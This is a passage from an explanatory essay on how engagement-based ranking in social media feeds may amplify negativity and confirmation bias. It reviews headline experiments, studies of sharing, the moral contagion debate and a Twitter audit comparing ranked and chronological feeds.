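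The calculation also assumes that the model predicts engagement perfectly. Real predictions are noisier, and if the noise affected u and b equally, both would shrink by the same proportion. But the bias may be easier to predict. An insult in the first line could be enough to predict an angry reply, while predicting whether our user would value a post might require knowing what she has already read. Suppose the model can predict all of the variation in b but only half of the variation in u. The top post of 100 would then have an expected b of 2.0 and an expected u of 1.0. The model would be choosing top posts mainly for their bias, even though u and b vary equally in real life.

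### Which biases need personal data

Negativity bias and confirmation bias enter a model in different ways. Most people share the first to some degree, whereas what counts as agreement depends on who is reading. To see why this matters, split the bias again:

b = n + x × c

A post's negativity increases engagement by n, which we assume for now is the same for everyone. The post also gets extra engagement c from people whose side it supports, and x is +1 for those people and −1 for people on the other side.

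A plain list of the most popular posts is identical for every user. If the town is evenly divided over the council, x averages zero across its residents, so c drops out and only n remains. The list then favours bad news, even though it uses no information about the reader. If 60 per cent of the residents dislike the council, x averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the list picks up a fifth of the agreement effect, in the majority's favour. An unpersonalised ranking can therefore favour posts that confirm the majority's views, but it can't do this for both sides at once.

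To do that, the system needs some evidence of x. A search query can supply it immediately. Someone who types "council wasted money on bridge" reveals more about her views than someone who types "bridge cost". A feed has to infer her side from her behaviour, but this takes little data. Suppose people who see one post from each side click on the one they agree with 60 per cent of the time. Each click multiplies the odds that the user belongs to that post's side by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After 50 such pairs, a typical user has chosen one side 30 times and the other 20 times. The net difference of ten multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the odds were even at the start, the probability that she belongs to the side she chose more often is now about 98 per cent. The system doesn't need a label for that side, because one entry in her list of numbers can represent it.

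The model uses other people's behaviour to predict reactions that our user's own history doesn't cover. According to X's code comments, as Antipov reports them, a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. If residents who distrust the council tend to reply to stories about wasted money, our user may start to see such stories before she has replied to any.

The number c can also be negative. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X's algorithm tended to amplify posts at odds with users' values because users engaged with posts they disagreed with often enough. A model trained on such engagement would learn to contradict people.

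Personal data can also weaken negativity, because n varies between people. About two in five people in the 17-country study of reactions to news showed no negativity bias or leaned towards good news, and a personalised model could learn to show them less negative news than the popular list does. The model will learn this only if their clicks and replies differ from other people's in the same way their bodily reactions did.

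### Two ways to lengthen a visit

Splitting a score into u and b treats each post separately. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model of inconsistent preferences, which already showed how a longer visit can leave a user worse off, also describes how a platform's attempts to improve lead to that outcome.

The platform chooses from what Kleinberg and colleagues call a content manifold, the set of all content it could show, arranged by underlying features. It can move through this set in many directions, such as towards shorter videos, angrier posts or longer articles. Some moves that raise engagement make users happier, and others make them less happy.

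As before, q is the chance that the user's thoughtful side wants another item, and p the chance that an item appeals to her impulsive side. Suppose a platform can change its content in one of two ways. Angrier posts would make it harder to put down and a little less worthwhile, while better-researched posts would do the reverse. With the same values as before (each wanted item worth 2, the time spent on any item worth 1), the formulas for visit length and net benefit give:

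| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.80 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Angrier | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Better researched | 0.85 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 6 |

Both changes lengthen visits, but the angrier posts lengthen them more. A platform that tested the two against each other and chose by visit length would therefore pick the angrier posts, and its users would then be no better off visiting than staying away. If it had tested only the better-researched posts against the current feed, it would have kept them, and users would have gained. So whether optimising for engagement helps or hurts users can depend on which alternatives the engineers test.

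Under this formula, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half an item to the average visit, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five. The endorsed part of the visit grows in the same accelerating way as q rises. Between changes of equal size, then, the one that raises whichever of p and q is already higher does better in tests. A platform whose content is already mostly worthwhile, or mostly tempting, would therefore have a reason to push it further in the same direction.

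This outcome depends on the invented numbers, and with a smaller change in p the better-researched posts would have won. Which directions a real platform's content allows has to be measured. The model also assumes that a person has two distinct selves, one of which is right, but people with mixed feelings about a feed may not fit that division.

### From behaviour back to preference

In a later paper with the economist Jens Ludwig, Kleinberg and colleagues explain why a platform can't separate u from b just by collecting more data. They define an inversion problem as one in which the goal depends on a mental state that the behavioural data do not measure directly. The analyst has to infer the state from the behaviour.

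They draw a comparison with a submarine commander who has no windows and relies on sonar. Sonar records how long sound takes to come back, and turning that time into a distance requires knowing how fast sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and saltiness. A million more return times would not replace that knowledge. They argue that clicks are harder to treat with caution because they look as though anyone could read them directly.

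Their example is an imaginary smart pantry that reorders food according to what its owner eats. It reliably restocks the milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos and has limited the problem by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects how quickly these are eaten and orders large ones. Its maker wants the owner to enjoy the pantry and recommend it to friends, and so has no wish to overfeed anyone. Although the pantry is good at predicting what the owner will eat, it fails to learn what the owner wants.

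The same problem arises where self-control is not involved. Engineers who automate the reading of X-rays usually train the model on radiologists' diagnoses. Radiologists may make as many as 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, according to research cited in *The Inversion Problem*. A model trained on their diagnoses also learns the errors they make when tired. The paper reports that no such system was known to take fatigue into account, and that the data typically did not include how long the radiologist had been working.

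A platform that observes only s can estimate the variance of s precisely, but not how much of it comes from u, the endorsed part, and how much from b, the bias. If the variance is 2, u and b might contribute 1 each, or 1.9 and 0.1, and the logs would look the same. A second measurement can separate them. Suppose the platform asks users whether they want more posts like this one, and the answers equal u plus some error unrelated to either u or b. The covariance between engagement and the answers is then var(u). If it is 1, half of the variation in engagement comes from bias. Even a small survey could be enough, provided that the error in people's answers really is unrelated to the bias. That condition would fail if, for example, people said they wanted less bad news because it sounds respectable.

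Patterns across several behaviours might also help. Mick found a disabled rule in X's code that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70 per cent if they drew more than seven reposts for every hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. He says X calls this "negativity". If so, its engineers were trying to infer how people felt about a post from the mix of actions they took on it. The rule could easily misfire, because a missing-child notice may also attract many more reposts than a typical post.

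*The Inversion Problem* is less convincing about harm. It cites randomised experiments in which people who disconnected from social media became happier, and treats the difference as a consequence of this mistake. But those people gave up the whole service, including the messages, the advertisements and the habit of checking a phone, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from ranking.

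### More automatic behaviour, more bias

If the argument about inversion is right, a system should pick up more bias from behaviour that takes less thought. Agan and colleagues tested this in a laboratory and on Facebook. In the laboratory, more automatic behaviour did seem to produce more biased algorithms. The advantage of a laboratory is that researchers can compare quick choices with slow ones without also comparing two commercial products.

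The Facebook audit compared News Feed with friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. It detected bias against other racial and religious groups only in News Feed.

The two published summaries differ about India. The abstract of the original study gives the example of Muslim users who were less likely to see posts from Hindu friends, while the later paper, *The Inversion Problem*, reports that posts from Muslim friends ranked much lower in Hindu users' feeds. Both can be true. For the United States, the later paper explicitly states that the bias ran in both directions between white and Black users. It adds that users often read only the first few posts, so they may miss a friend's lower-ranked posts.

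The selection formula shows why a bias might be obvious in one product and undetectable in the other. If automatic scrolling gave b a variance of 1, as in the earlier table, the top item of 100 would have an expected b of 1.8. If careful choice cut that variance to 0.1, the expected b would fall to about 0.24. An audit could miss an effect that small, so failing to detect a bias doesn't rule out a small one.

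Agan's team studied prejudice between groups, which is neither negativity bias nor confirmation bias. Applying their results to bad news assumes that people also react to it quickly and without much thought. That seems plausible for a glance or an angry reply. But someone who reads a long investigation to the end because it confirms her view of the council has probably chosen to do so.

Whether attention is deliberate matters for the signals that platforms now collect. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, thought it a good sign that Twitter's 2023 formula appeared to ignore how long people paused over a post, because optimising for pauses promotes things people can't help staring at. X's August 2026 code gives a weight of 0.004 to each second of predicted viewing time, according to JOPR. On the face of it, ten extra seconds would raise a post's score as much as an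 extra 8 percentage points in the predicted chance of a like, although the model may rescale its predictions in ways that change this comparison. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that Musk then announced a ranking model that better predicts viewing time, and a model for gathering candidate posts that is trained to find ones people read to the end. Finishing a long article usually takes deliberate effort, whereas pausing at a picture of a car crash takes none. A total in seconds combines these two kinds of attention, although Agan and colleagues' results suggest that a model would learn rather different things from each.

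### Retraining on the feed's own results

So far the data have come from people who could react to any item. In practice, our user can react only to what the system shows her, and her reactions help train its next version. A small simulation shows that whether this loop makes a bias grow depends on how the system uses the data.

Suppose she engages with 6 per cent of the gloomy posts she sees and 5 per cent of the others, and her feed starts with equal numbers of each. Engineers retrain the system every week, and under a crude rule it divides each week's feed in proportion to the engagements each kind of post received the week before. The ratio of gloomy posts to others then grows by a factor of 6/5 every week, because gloomy posts gain both from her slight preference and from having been shown more often.

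For each kind of post, a more careful rule divides her engagements by the number of times she saw it, then allocates the feed in proportion to those rates. The rates remain 6 and 5 per cent however many gloomy posts she sees, so the gloomy share of the feed stays at 6/11.

People also tire of what they see often. In a third version, the crude rule applies, but her engagement with gloomy posts falls as their share of the feed grows, from 8 per cent when they are very rare to 4 per cent when she sees nothing else. When they make up half the feed, the rate is 6 per cent, as before.

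| How the system learns | Gloomy share at the start | After 10 weeks | After 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From counts of engagements | 50% | 86% | 97% |
| From counts, and she tires of gloom | 50% | 71% | 74% |
| From engagements per view | 50% | 55% | 55% |

With the crude rule, a difference of one percentage point is enough for one kind of item to fill almost the whole feed in five months, though her taste has not changed. If she gets bored with that kind, its share levels off at about three quarters, where she engages with both kinds equally often. With the careful rule, retraining does not strengthen the bias after the first week.

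The careful rule can still fail if the system stops showing one kind of post. Suppose it tries 20 posts of each kind and then shows only the kind with the higher engagement rate. If her true rate for cheerful posts is 5 per cent, there is a 36 per cent chance that she will engage with none of the 20. If that happens and she engages with even one gloomy post, the system will stop showing cheerful posts and never collect the data that could correct its mistake. Bad luck could eliminate the gloomy posts in the same way, so the loop makes early accidents permanent, but it would favour bad news systematically only if people reacted to bad news more often in the trial.

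Engineers can prevent this by continuing to show some posts that the model rates poorly. X does a version of this. JOPR found that X's system can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. This is meant to help new authors, but it also gives the model evidence about posts it would otherwise have ranked too low for people to see.

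Another remedy is to divide each recorded engagement by the probability that the system would show that post. Suppose gloomy posts fill 90 per cent of the feed. Out of every 100 posts, our user engages with 5.4 gloomy ones and 0.5 others on average. Dividing by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 6 and 5, her true rates of engagement per 100 posts of each kind. The method doesn't work for posts that had no chance of appearing, because it would mean dividing by zero. It also doesn't remove her original bias. If she replies to 6 per cent of gloomy posts out of habit and would rather not see them, the corrected rate will still reflect her habit rather than her preference.

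Retraining therefore adds least where the original bias has already had its full effect. If a feed sorted strictly by predicted engagement, and all posts of the same kind had the same prediction, it would put every gloomy post above all the others from the first week, and retraining could not strengthen the bias further. Retraining matters more in feeds that show each kind of content in proportion to its past success, or that learn from totals such as the number of likes.

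All three versions of the simulation leave out the possibility that the feed changes what our user enjoys, or that authors start writing gloomier posts because those rank well. Either would change the rates themselves, so dividing by views would not correct for it.

Published code reveals little about how strong these loops are on a real platform. The ranking formula Twitter released in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan warned against concluding that their audiences grew by the same factor. The change in reach could have been smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on how users responded and how the system then responded to them. Readers can't work out the actual change from the code, though Twitter could measure it with an experiment.

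## Negativity bias: what people engage with and what ranking adds

An engagement-based feed can exploit negativity bias only if people engage more with negative posts than with otherwise similar posts, and the ranking shows them more negative posts than the accounts they follow would supply. One condition can be true without the other, for example if people click on bad news but then often press "not interested". Headline experiments and share counts test the first condition, while testing the second requires comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one.

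### Clicks on headlines

When a negative story gets more clicks than a positive one, the reason may be that its news is more important. Data from the news site Upworthy largely avoid this problem. Its editors commonly wrote 25 headlines for a story, picked the most promising, and showed these to visitors at random to see which drew the most clicks. An article about our user's bridge might have appeared to some visitors as "What one town paid for its new bridge" and to others as "The awful truth about one town's new bridge". Both headlines would have linked to the same article, so any difference in clicks beyond chance would have come from the headline.

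Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed headline tests that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. They kept only tests with at least two different headlines, which left 12,448 tests and 53,699 headlines, with 2.8 million clicks from 205 million views. They had fixed their hypotheses and methods using a separate sample before they received this one, so they could not keep trying analyses until one worked. They counted the positive and negative words in each headline using a standard word list.

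In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. The average click rate was 1.39 per cent, so one more negative word would raise clicks per 10,000 views from 139 to about 142. Other features of a headline can matter far more. Upworthy tested four headlines for the same story, all containing a negative word, and their click rates ranged from 0.66 to 1.10 per cent.

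Only sad words attracted more clicks, although the team had expected angry and fearful words to do so too. An increase of one standard deviation in sad words raised the odds of a click by 0.7 per cent. The same increase lowered the odds by 0.7 per cent for fearful words and by 0.9 per cent for joyful words. Angry words had no detectable effect, although the data could not rule out a small one. Psychologists class anger and fear as high-arousal emotions and sadness as a low-arousal one, so these results don't fit the idea that people click on whatever agitates them. In a more exploratory analysis, some blends of emotions, including outrage, were associated with more clicks.

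Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words. An editor who writes "heartbreaking" may also write more vividly in other ways, and the estimated effect of negative words will include some of the effect of that vividness. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but they could not adjust for everything that makes one headline better than another.

The archive of tests later turned out to have a fault. Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published it, says another scholar noticed that headlines in the same test had sometimes received suspiciously unequal numbers of views. The best guess is that a cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with surges of visitors, served everyone the same headline until the stored copy expired, then served everyone the next one. Morning readers might therefore have seen one headline and evening readers another. In a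 correction to the paper that introduced the archive, Matias, Munger and colleagues count 7,004 tests at risk, 22 per cent of the total, all from between June 2013 and January 2014. When Robertson and colleagues left these tests out, their results were nearly identical.

The effect of negativity on clicks also held when researchers measured tone differently. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the original numbers exactly and then had two large language models judge the headlines instead of counting words. Negative headlines still drew more clicks, but positive headlines no longer drew fewer, as they had in the original study. That original finding about positive headlines was probably less secure, because one of the most common "positive" words counted was "pretty", which may often have meant "fairly".

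All of this concerns one unusual site. Upworthy marketed itself as a source of positive news and was a pioneer of clickbait. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint, draws on more than 150,000 randomised headline tests from 398 news platforms and reports no average effect of negative language. The effect varied greatly between platforms, and neither their content nor their structure explained why.

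Five further experiments in the preprint, with 8,369 participants, suggest that the effect of negative language depends on readers' goals. Participants who wanted credible information saw negative language as a sign of manipulation and engaged less. For those who wanted enjoyment, the same language could add to the appeal. Both sets of headline tests could be right if Upworthy's visitors mostly came for entertainment, but that is a guess. Tests across 398 platforms should still count for more than tests on Upworthy alone in judging whether bad news generally gets more clicks.

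Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed the choices of roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found lasting differences between individuals in how strongly they favoured negative stories. The 17-country laboratory study had found such differences in bodily reactions, and the SmartNews data show them in clicks, which a ranking system can learn from.

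### Shares and the political out-group

Other people can see a share or a reply, unlike a click. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. They counted the emotional words in each post and the words that named a political side, such as "leftist", "Republican" or a politician's name. They then estimated how the number of shares changed with each additional word of either kind, controlling for the account's follower count and for links and pictures.

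Each word that named the opposing side was associated with 67 per cent more shares. Each negative word was associated with 14 per cent more shares, and each positive word with 5 per cent fewer. Words that named the poster's own side made no reliable difference. Each word naming opponents was associated with 99 per cent more shares for politicians and 41 per cent more for news outlets. Posts from conservative outlets on Facebook were an exception, with about 2 per cent fewer shares for each negative word.

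A post counts as using out-group language if it names the other side, even if it doesn't attack it. For example, one of the most-shared posts in the data, from a liberal outlet, simply announced that Donald Trump had been impeached. However, the reactions suggest that hostility was common. Each additional word naming the other side was associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions. "Haha" reactions also rose sharply, which may reflect mockery.

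A second problem, harder to dismiss, is that Facebook and Twitter were already ranking these posts. If their systems showed posts about opponents to more people, those posts would have collected more shares even if users had no particular preference for them. Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and that they could not tell how the platforms' algorithms had contributed.

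Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, avoided this problem by returning to Upworthy, which assigned headlines to visitors at random. Headlines with only negative language drew 4.3 per cent more clicks, those with only words about group identity drew 5.9 per cent more, and those with both drew 9.9 per cent more, close to the sum of the two. Negative language about an out-group raised clicks by 14.1 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for negative language about the in-group. Upworthy's archive has no information on individual readers, so the in-group and out-group labels rest on an assumption about which groups its audience belonged to. Even so, this is the best evidence that hostility towards out-groups attracts engagement by itself, and it is consistent with the much larger correlation on social media.

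### The dispute over moral-emotional words

Researchers also debate the effect of words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". In 2017 William Brady and colleagues reported that each such word in a tweet about gun control, same-sex marriage or climate change was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. They called the effect moral contagion. If it is real, a ranking system that predicts retweets would learn to favour moralised posts.

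Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced that result from the original data and then tried the method on six other collections of tweets. Before they adjusted for other features of the tweets, moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in only two of them. In the COVID-19 collection, the association fell from 15 per cent to a statistically insignificant 1 per cent after they made the same adjustments as the original study.

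Burton and colleagues also tested an absurd alternative, counting how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. A higher count predicted more retweets in four of the six collections. In tweets about the #MeToo movement, each additional X, Y or Z was associated with 13 per cent more retweets. The letter count predicted retweets better than the count of moral-emotional words alone in five of the six collections. The connection is surely indirect. Longer tweets contain more of every letter, for example, and length could affect retweets for other reasons. In data this large, such connections easily pass the usual tests of statistical significance.

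Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a preregistered replication on 849,266 posts. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15 per cent more sharing. When they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million posts, the figure was 12 per cent, with a confidence interval from 6 to 19 per cent. The association also appeared when they used the language model GPT-3.5 to identify moral-emotional content.

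The reply answers the complaint that the finding does not generalise by showing that, on average, it does, at a little over half the original size. It doesn't answer the point about X, Y and Z, because a misleading correlation can replicate as reliably as a causal one. The Upworthy experiments also give reason for caution. Robertson and colleagues found that moral words lowered the click rate, and that negative words raised it less when moral words were also present. They suggest that people share partly to show others which side they are on, and have no such reason when they click in private. If so, a system trained on shares would learn to favour moralised posts, and one trained on clicks might learn to avoid them.

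### Studies that find no preference for bad news

The largest contrary result comes from Facebook. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, collected 6.1 million posts by 97 news organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain from January 2020 to April 2024. They trained a language model to label each post as negative or not, and estimated the engagement that a typical outlet's post would get on a typical day. Negative posts got 15 per cent fewer reactions and 13 per cent fewer comments than others. Among political posts, the gaps were larger, at 17 and 18 per cent. Overall, negativity made no significant difference to shares.

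Negative posts were also fairly rare, at about 12.6 per cent of the total. If they get 15 per cent fewer reactions than other posts, they should collect about 11 per cent of all reactions, which is within the 10 to 13 per cent that Talaga and colleagues estimate for engagement as a whole. These figures do not fit the picture of a news feed in which bad news gets most of the attention.

This study, though, has the same weakness as Rathje and colleagues' study of shares when used as evidence of people's tastes. The counts depend on whom Facebook showed each post to. If its ranking system showed bad news to fewer people, bad news would get fewer reactions even if people liked it just as much. The study also compares different stories, so unlike Upworthy's tests, it can't separate tone from subject. And the data don't include clicks, so they miss people who may read a whole report about a fatal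 accident without wanting to react to it.

Results differ even among studies that look only at sharing. In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024), which covers 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites, social media users were 1.91 times as likely to share links to negative articles, although the effect varied by site and platform. These users were choosing from everything a site had published, whereas in the study by Talaga and colleagues, the outlets had already chosen which stories to post. This may be one reason the results disagree.

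Positive content does better in some settings. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* reports that each positive word in a tweet about a COVID-19 research paper was associated with 7.5 per cent more retweets, while negative words had no significant effect. Talaga and colleagues list a 2012 study by Berger and Milkman among those in which people shared positive content more. Rathje and colleagues note that the New York Times' most-emailed articles lean positive, as do popular articles about science. They suggest that people share whatever makes them look good to their audience. Emailing a friend an article about a new telescope can do that, and so can attacking the other party in front of political allies.

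### What a ranking would make of effects this small

An effect of 2.3 per cent sounds too small to change a feed, but selection at the top magnifies it. To see by how much, suppose that a platform ranks posts by a single kind of engagement and shows the top 1 per cent. Suppose also that the logarithm of a post's predicted engagement follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, so that a post one standard deviation above the middle gets about 4.5 times as much engagement as a typical one. A word that multiplies engagement by r then moves a post up by ln(r)/1.5 standard deviations, with these results:

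| Word added to a post | r | Chance of reaching the top 1 per cent, relative to a similar post without the word |
|---|---|---|
| Negative word, judging by clicks on Upworthy | 1.023 | 1.04 |
| Negative word, judging by shares on social media | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| Word naming political opponents, judging by shares | 1.67 | 2.4 |

The spread of 1.5 is invented, and the last two rows treat correlations as causes. Still, the calculation shows why it matters which behaviour a platform counts. Selection nearly doubles the advantage of a negative word in each case, but for clicks the advantage is still only 4 per cent, which few users would notice. A post that names political opponents would appear more than twice as often. If a ranked feed is much more negative than a chronological one, a general preference for negative words is unlikely to be the only reason.

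### What Twitter's ranking added

The best test of the second premise is the audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-based feed. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed. An overlay hid the feed during collection, so participants did not see the tweets before the survey. The researchers excluded advertisements.

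Participants then rated all the tweets without the two feeds being separated on the screen. For every tweet they judged which emotions the author was expressing, reported how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets they also judged the author's leaning and hostility towards the other side, and said whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. These are the main differences between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations:

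| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Sadness expressed by authors | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed by authors | +0.23 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
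| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If anger scores in both feeds were normally distributed with the same spread, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that a randomly chosen tweet from the engagement-based feed scored higher for anger than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. For hostility to the out-group, the figure would be 57%. A user might not notice these moderate differences in a single pair of tweets but could well notice them over weeks of scrolling.

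The gap in anger between the two feeds was wider among political tweets than among tweets overall, so a larger number of political tweets can't fully explain the extra anger. The ranking was selecting angrier political tweets than the user would have seen from the accounts they followed.

The engagement-based feed left readers feeling more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry because platforms test their algorithms partly on whether users come back. The rise in happiness is hard to explain by negativity alone, since a system that favoured only bleak content should not have caused it.

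Internal tests at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based feed. Yet users wanted to see its tweets only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, and they wanted to see its political tweets less. Unless the mix of topics changed, the non-political tweets must have improved enough to make up for the political ones. A user could therefore be right that the ranked feed is better overall but worse at choosing political tweets for her.

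The participants were younger than American Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53 per cent were under 35, compared with 33 per cent) and more of them were Democrats (56 per cent, compared with 43 per cent). They also rated around twenty tweets in a row, which may have tired them, and they might normally have scrolled past many of those tweets. The researchers found similar results when they used only the first five tweets from each feed.

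Bouchaud and colleagues (2023) also compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one, in an audit from the same period. According to Milli and colleagues, the audit found that ranking selected more emotionally charged tweets. That supports the claim that Twitter's ranking added emotion beyond what users would see from the accounts they chose to follow, but emotional tweets can be joyful as well as angry. Both audits describe Twitter before X replaced its ranking model, and neither can show what another platform's system does.

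### Ranking the same tweets by what people wanted

Milli and colleagues also tested what would happen if Twitter ranked by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, then built each participant a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility between political groups than the engagement-based feed, and more happiness.

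Nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because the new feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Readers also felt no better about either side after seeing the new feed than after seeing the engagement-based one.

The researchers improved this by changing how they broke ties between tweets with the same score. Instead of choosing at random, they tried preferring the tweet without hostility towards a political group. The resulting feed showed much less hostile content than either of Twitter's feeds, without showing readers more from their own side. Ties are common on a scale with only three values, so the tie-breaking rule could affect much of the feed. If a reader said yes to 15 tweets, for example, the original rule would have chosen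 the ten for her feed at random from those 15.

These results come from a pool of only about twenty different tweets per participant, and engagement-based ranking had already picked about half of them. If people could grade tweets finely, and their grades followed a normal distribution, the best 10 of 20 would average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the best 10 of 1,000 would average about 2.6. A real feed ranked by stated preference could therefore differ from the current feed much more than this experiment suggests. It might remove far more anger and far more tweets from political opponents. Alternatively, as Milli and colleagues point out, users might welcome polite tweets from opponents if the pool contained enough of them.

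### Negative, arousing or hostile

A feed could fill with angry posts because people engage with whatever is negative, with whatever provokes strong emotion, or with attacks on people they dislike. An angry tweet about the opposing party fits all three explanations, so distinguishing between them requires posts that fit only some of them.

On Upworthy, fearful words reduced clicks, and negative language about out-groups had almost nine times the effect of negative language about in-groups. If people had a general preference for negative content, fear as well as sadness should raise engagement, and it should matter little who the bad news is about. The 398-platform study found no average effect of negativity. On this evidence, the first premise is weak in its general form. Some audiences and individuals do prefer bad news, but a ranking system that promotes negative content will not reliably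 raise engagement.

Arousal is a somewhat better explanation, at least for sharing. Rathje and colleagues summarise earlier research in which strong emotions spread whether positive, like awe, or negative, like anger. Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* reports that the news posts most likely to go viral were both negative and highly arousing. The rise in readers' happiness in the Twitter audit also fits this explanation. However, Twitter's ranking increased anxiety and sadness by almost the same amount, even though anxiety is more arousing, and it increased anger twice as much as either.

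That points towards hostility, although a person can be angry about a broken bridge without hating anybody. In the audit, hostility to political opponents rose by 0.24 standard deviations, while anger in political tweets rose by 0.75, so much of the added anger may have had other targets. The comparison is rough because the survey measured them differently. But the Upworthy experiments on out-groups, the social media data on sharing, and the concentration of the extra anger in political tweets all suggest that the target matters.

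What people engage with can change with political events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts by partisan accounts in the United States in 2024. Hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement for both Republicans and Democrats. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump on 13 July, and after Joe Biden ended his campaign on 21 July, expressions of solidarity with one's own side predicted engagement significantly better than before. A model that learns from recent behaviour could follow such a change, so the amount of hostility in a feed may partly reflect political events at the time.

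The second premise has better support, though it is limited. In February 2023, Twitter's ranking added anger and hostility beyond what people's choice of accounts would have brought them. The ranking also used signals that suit hostility. The weights Twitter published that year favoured replies heavily over likes, and the evidence that people are drawn to anger is weakest for clicks. Participants in the audit said they wanted the political tweets less, which meets the condition that people would have chosen differently on reflection. The feed as a whole doesn't meet that condition, because participants wanted its tweets slightly more.

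## Confirmation bias: whether feeds and search engines favour agreement

A ranking system can learn from everyone's behaviour that people generally favour bad news, but to favour agreement it needs some evidence of what each reader believes. Our user, who distrusts her town council, clicks on posts that criticise it and scrolls past posts that defend it. In the usual account, the model learns to predict these clicks and ranks the critical posts higher, and her feed narrows as the model retrains on her reactions to them. The writer Eli Pariser called the result a filter bubble. "Echo chamber" is a looser term that also covers the friends and outlets people choose for themselves.

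This account could be wrong at any step. People may not click mostly on what they agree with, or the model may learn something else from their behaviour. A feed can also favour agreement without continuing to narrow. Most studies cover a single point in time, so they can show whether people prefer content they agree with and whether ranking adds to that preference, but they provide little evidence on whether feeds keep narrowing.

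### What people choose for themselves

People select news that suits them even where no algorithm is involved. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, which compares news diets in several European countries and the United States, divides outlets into left, centre and right. The average person generally got more than 75 per cent of their online political news from one camp, and in some cases more than 90 per cent. That camp could be the centre, though, and moderate outlets made up a substantial part of what people read.

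*Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) estimates that about 4 per cent of Americans were segregated by party in their online news between 2016 and 2019, compared with 17 per cent through television. A television channel shows every viewer the same programme, so audiences can become segregated without personalised ranking. A partisan audience on a social network is therefore weak evidence that the network's algorithm created it.

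Choosing an outlet is different from reacting to a post that appears in a feed. PsyPost's *The confrontation effect revealed* describes experiments in which researchers used paid advertisements to place posts for or against gun control, Obamacare or Donald Trump in the feeds of liberals and conservatives. On all three topics, people were more likely to click and comment on posts that opposed their views, which the researchers called the confrontation effect. Liberals, for example, engaged more with posts supporting Trump than with posts criticising him. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* reports that the researchers also found the effect on Twitter and in online experiments, including during the 2020 presidential election, and that outrage was often the reason.

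So the assumption that people engage with what they agree with holds better for the sources they seek out than for the posts they are shown. Our user may subscribe only to a newspaper that attacks the council and still spend her evening arguing under the council's posts. A model trained on her subscriptions would infer different preferences from one trained on her comments.

### What Facebook's ranking added

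Researchers at Facebook published the first large study of the question in 2015. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, used six months of data on 10.1 million users. They measured how much political content was cross-cutting, meaning that it came from the other political side, in what a user's friends shared, what appeared in the user's News Feed, and what the user clicked on. They concluded that friendships and clicks filtered out more cross-cutting content than ranking did.

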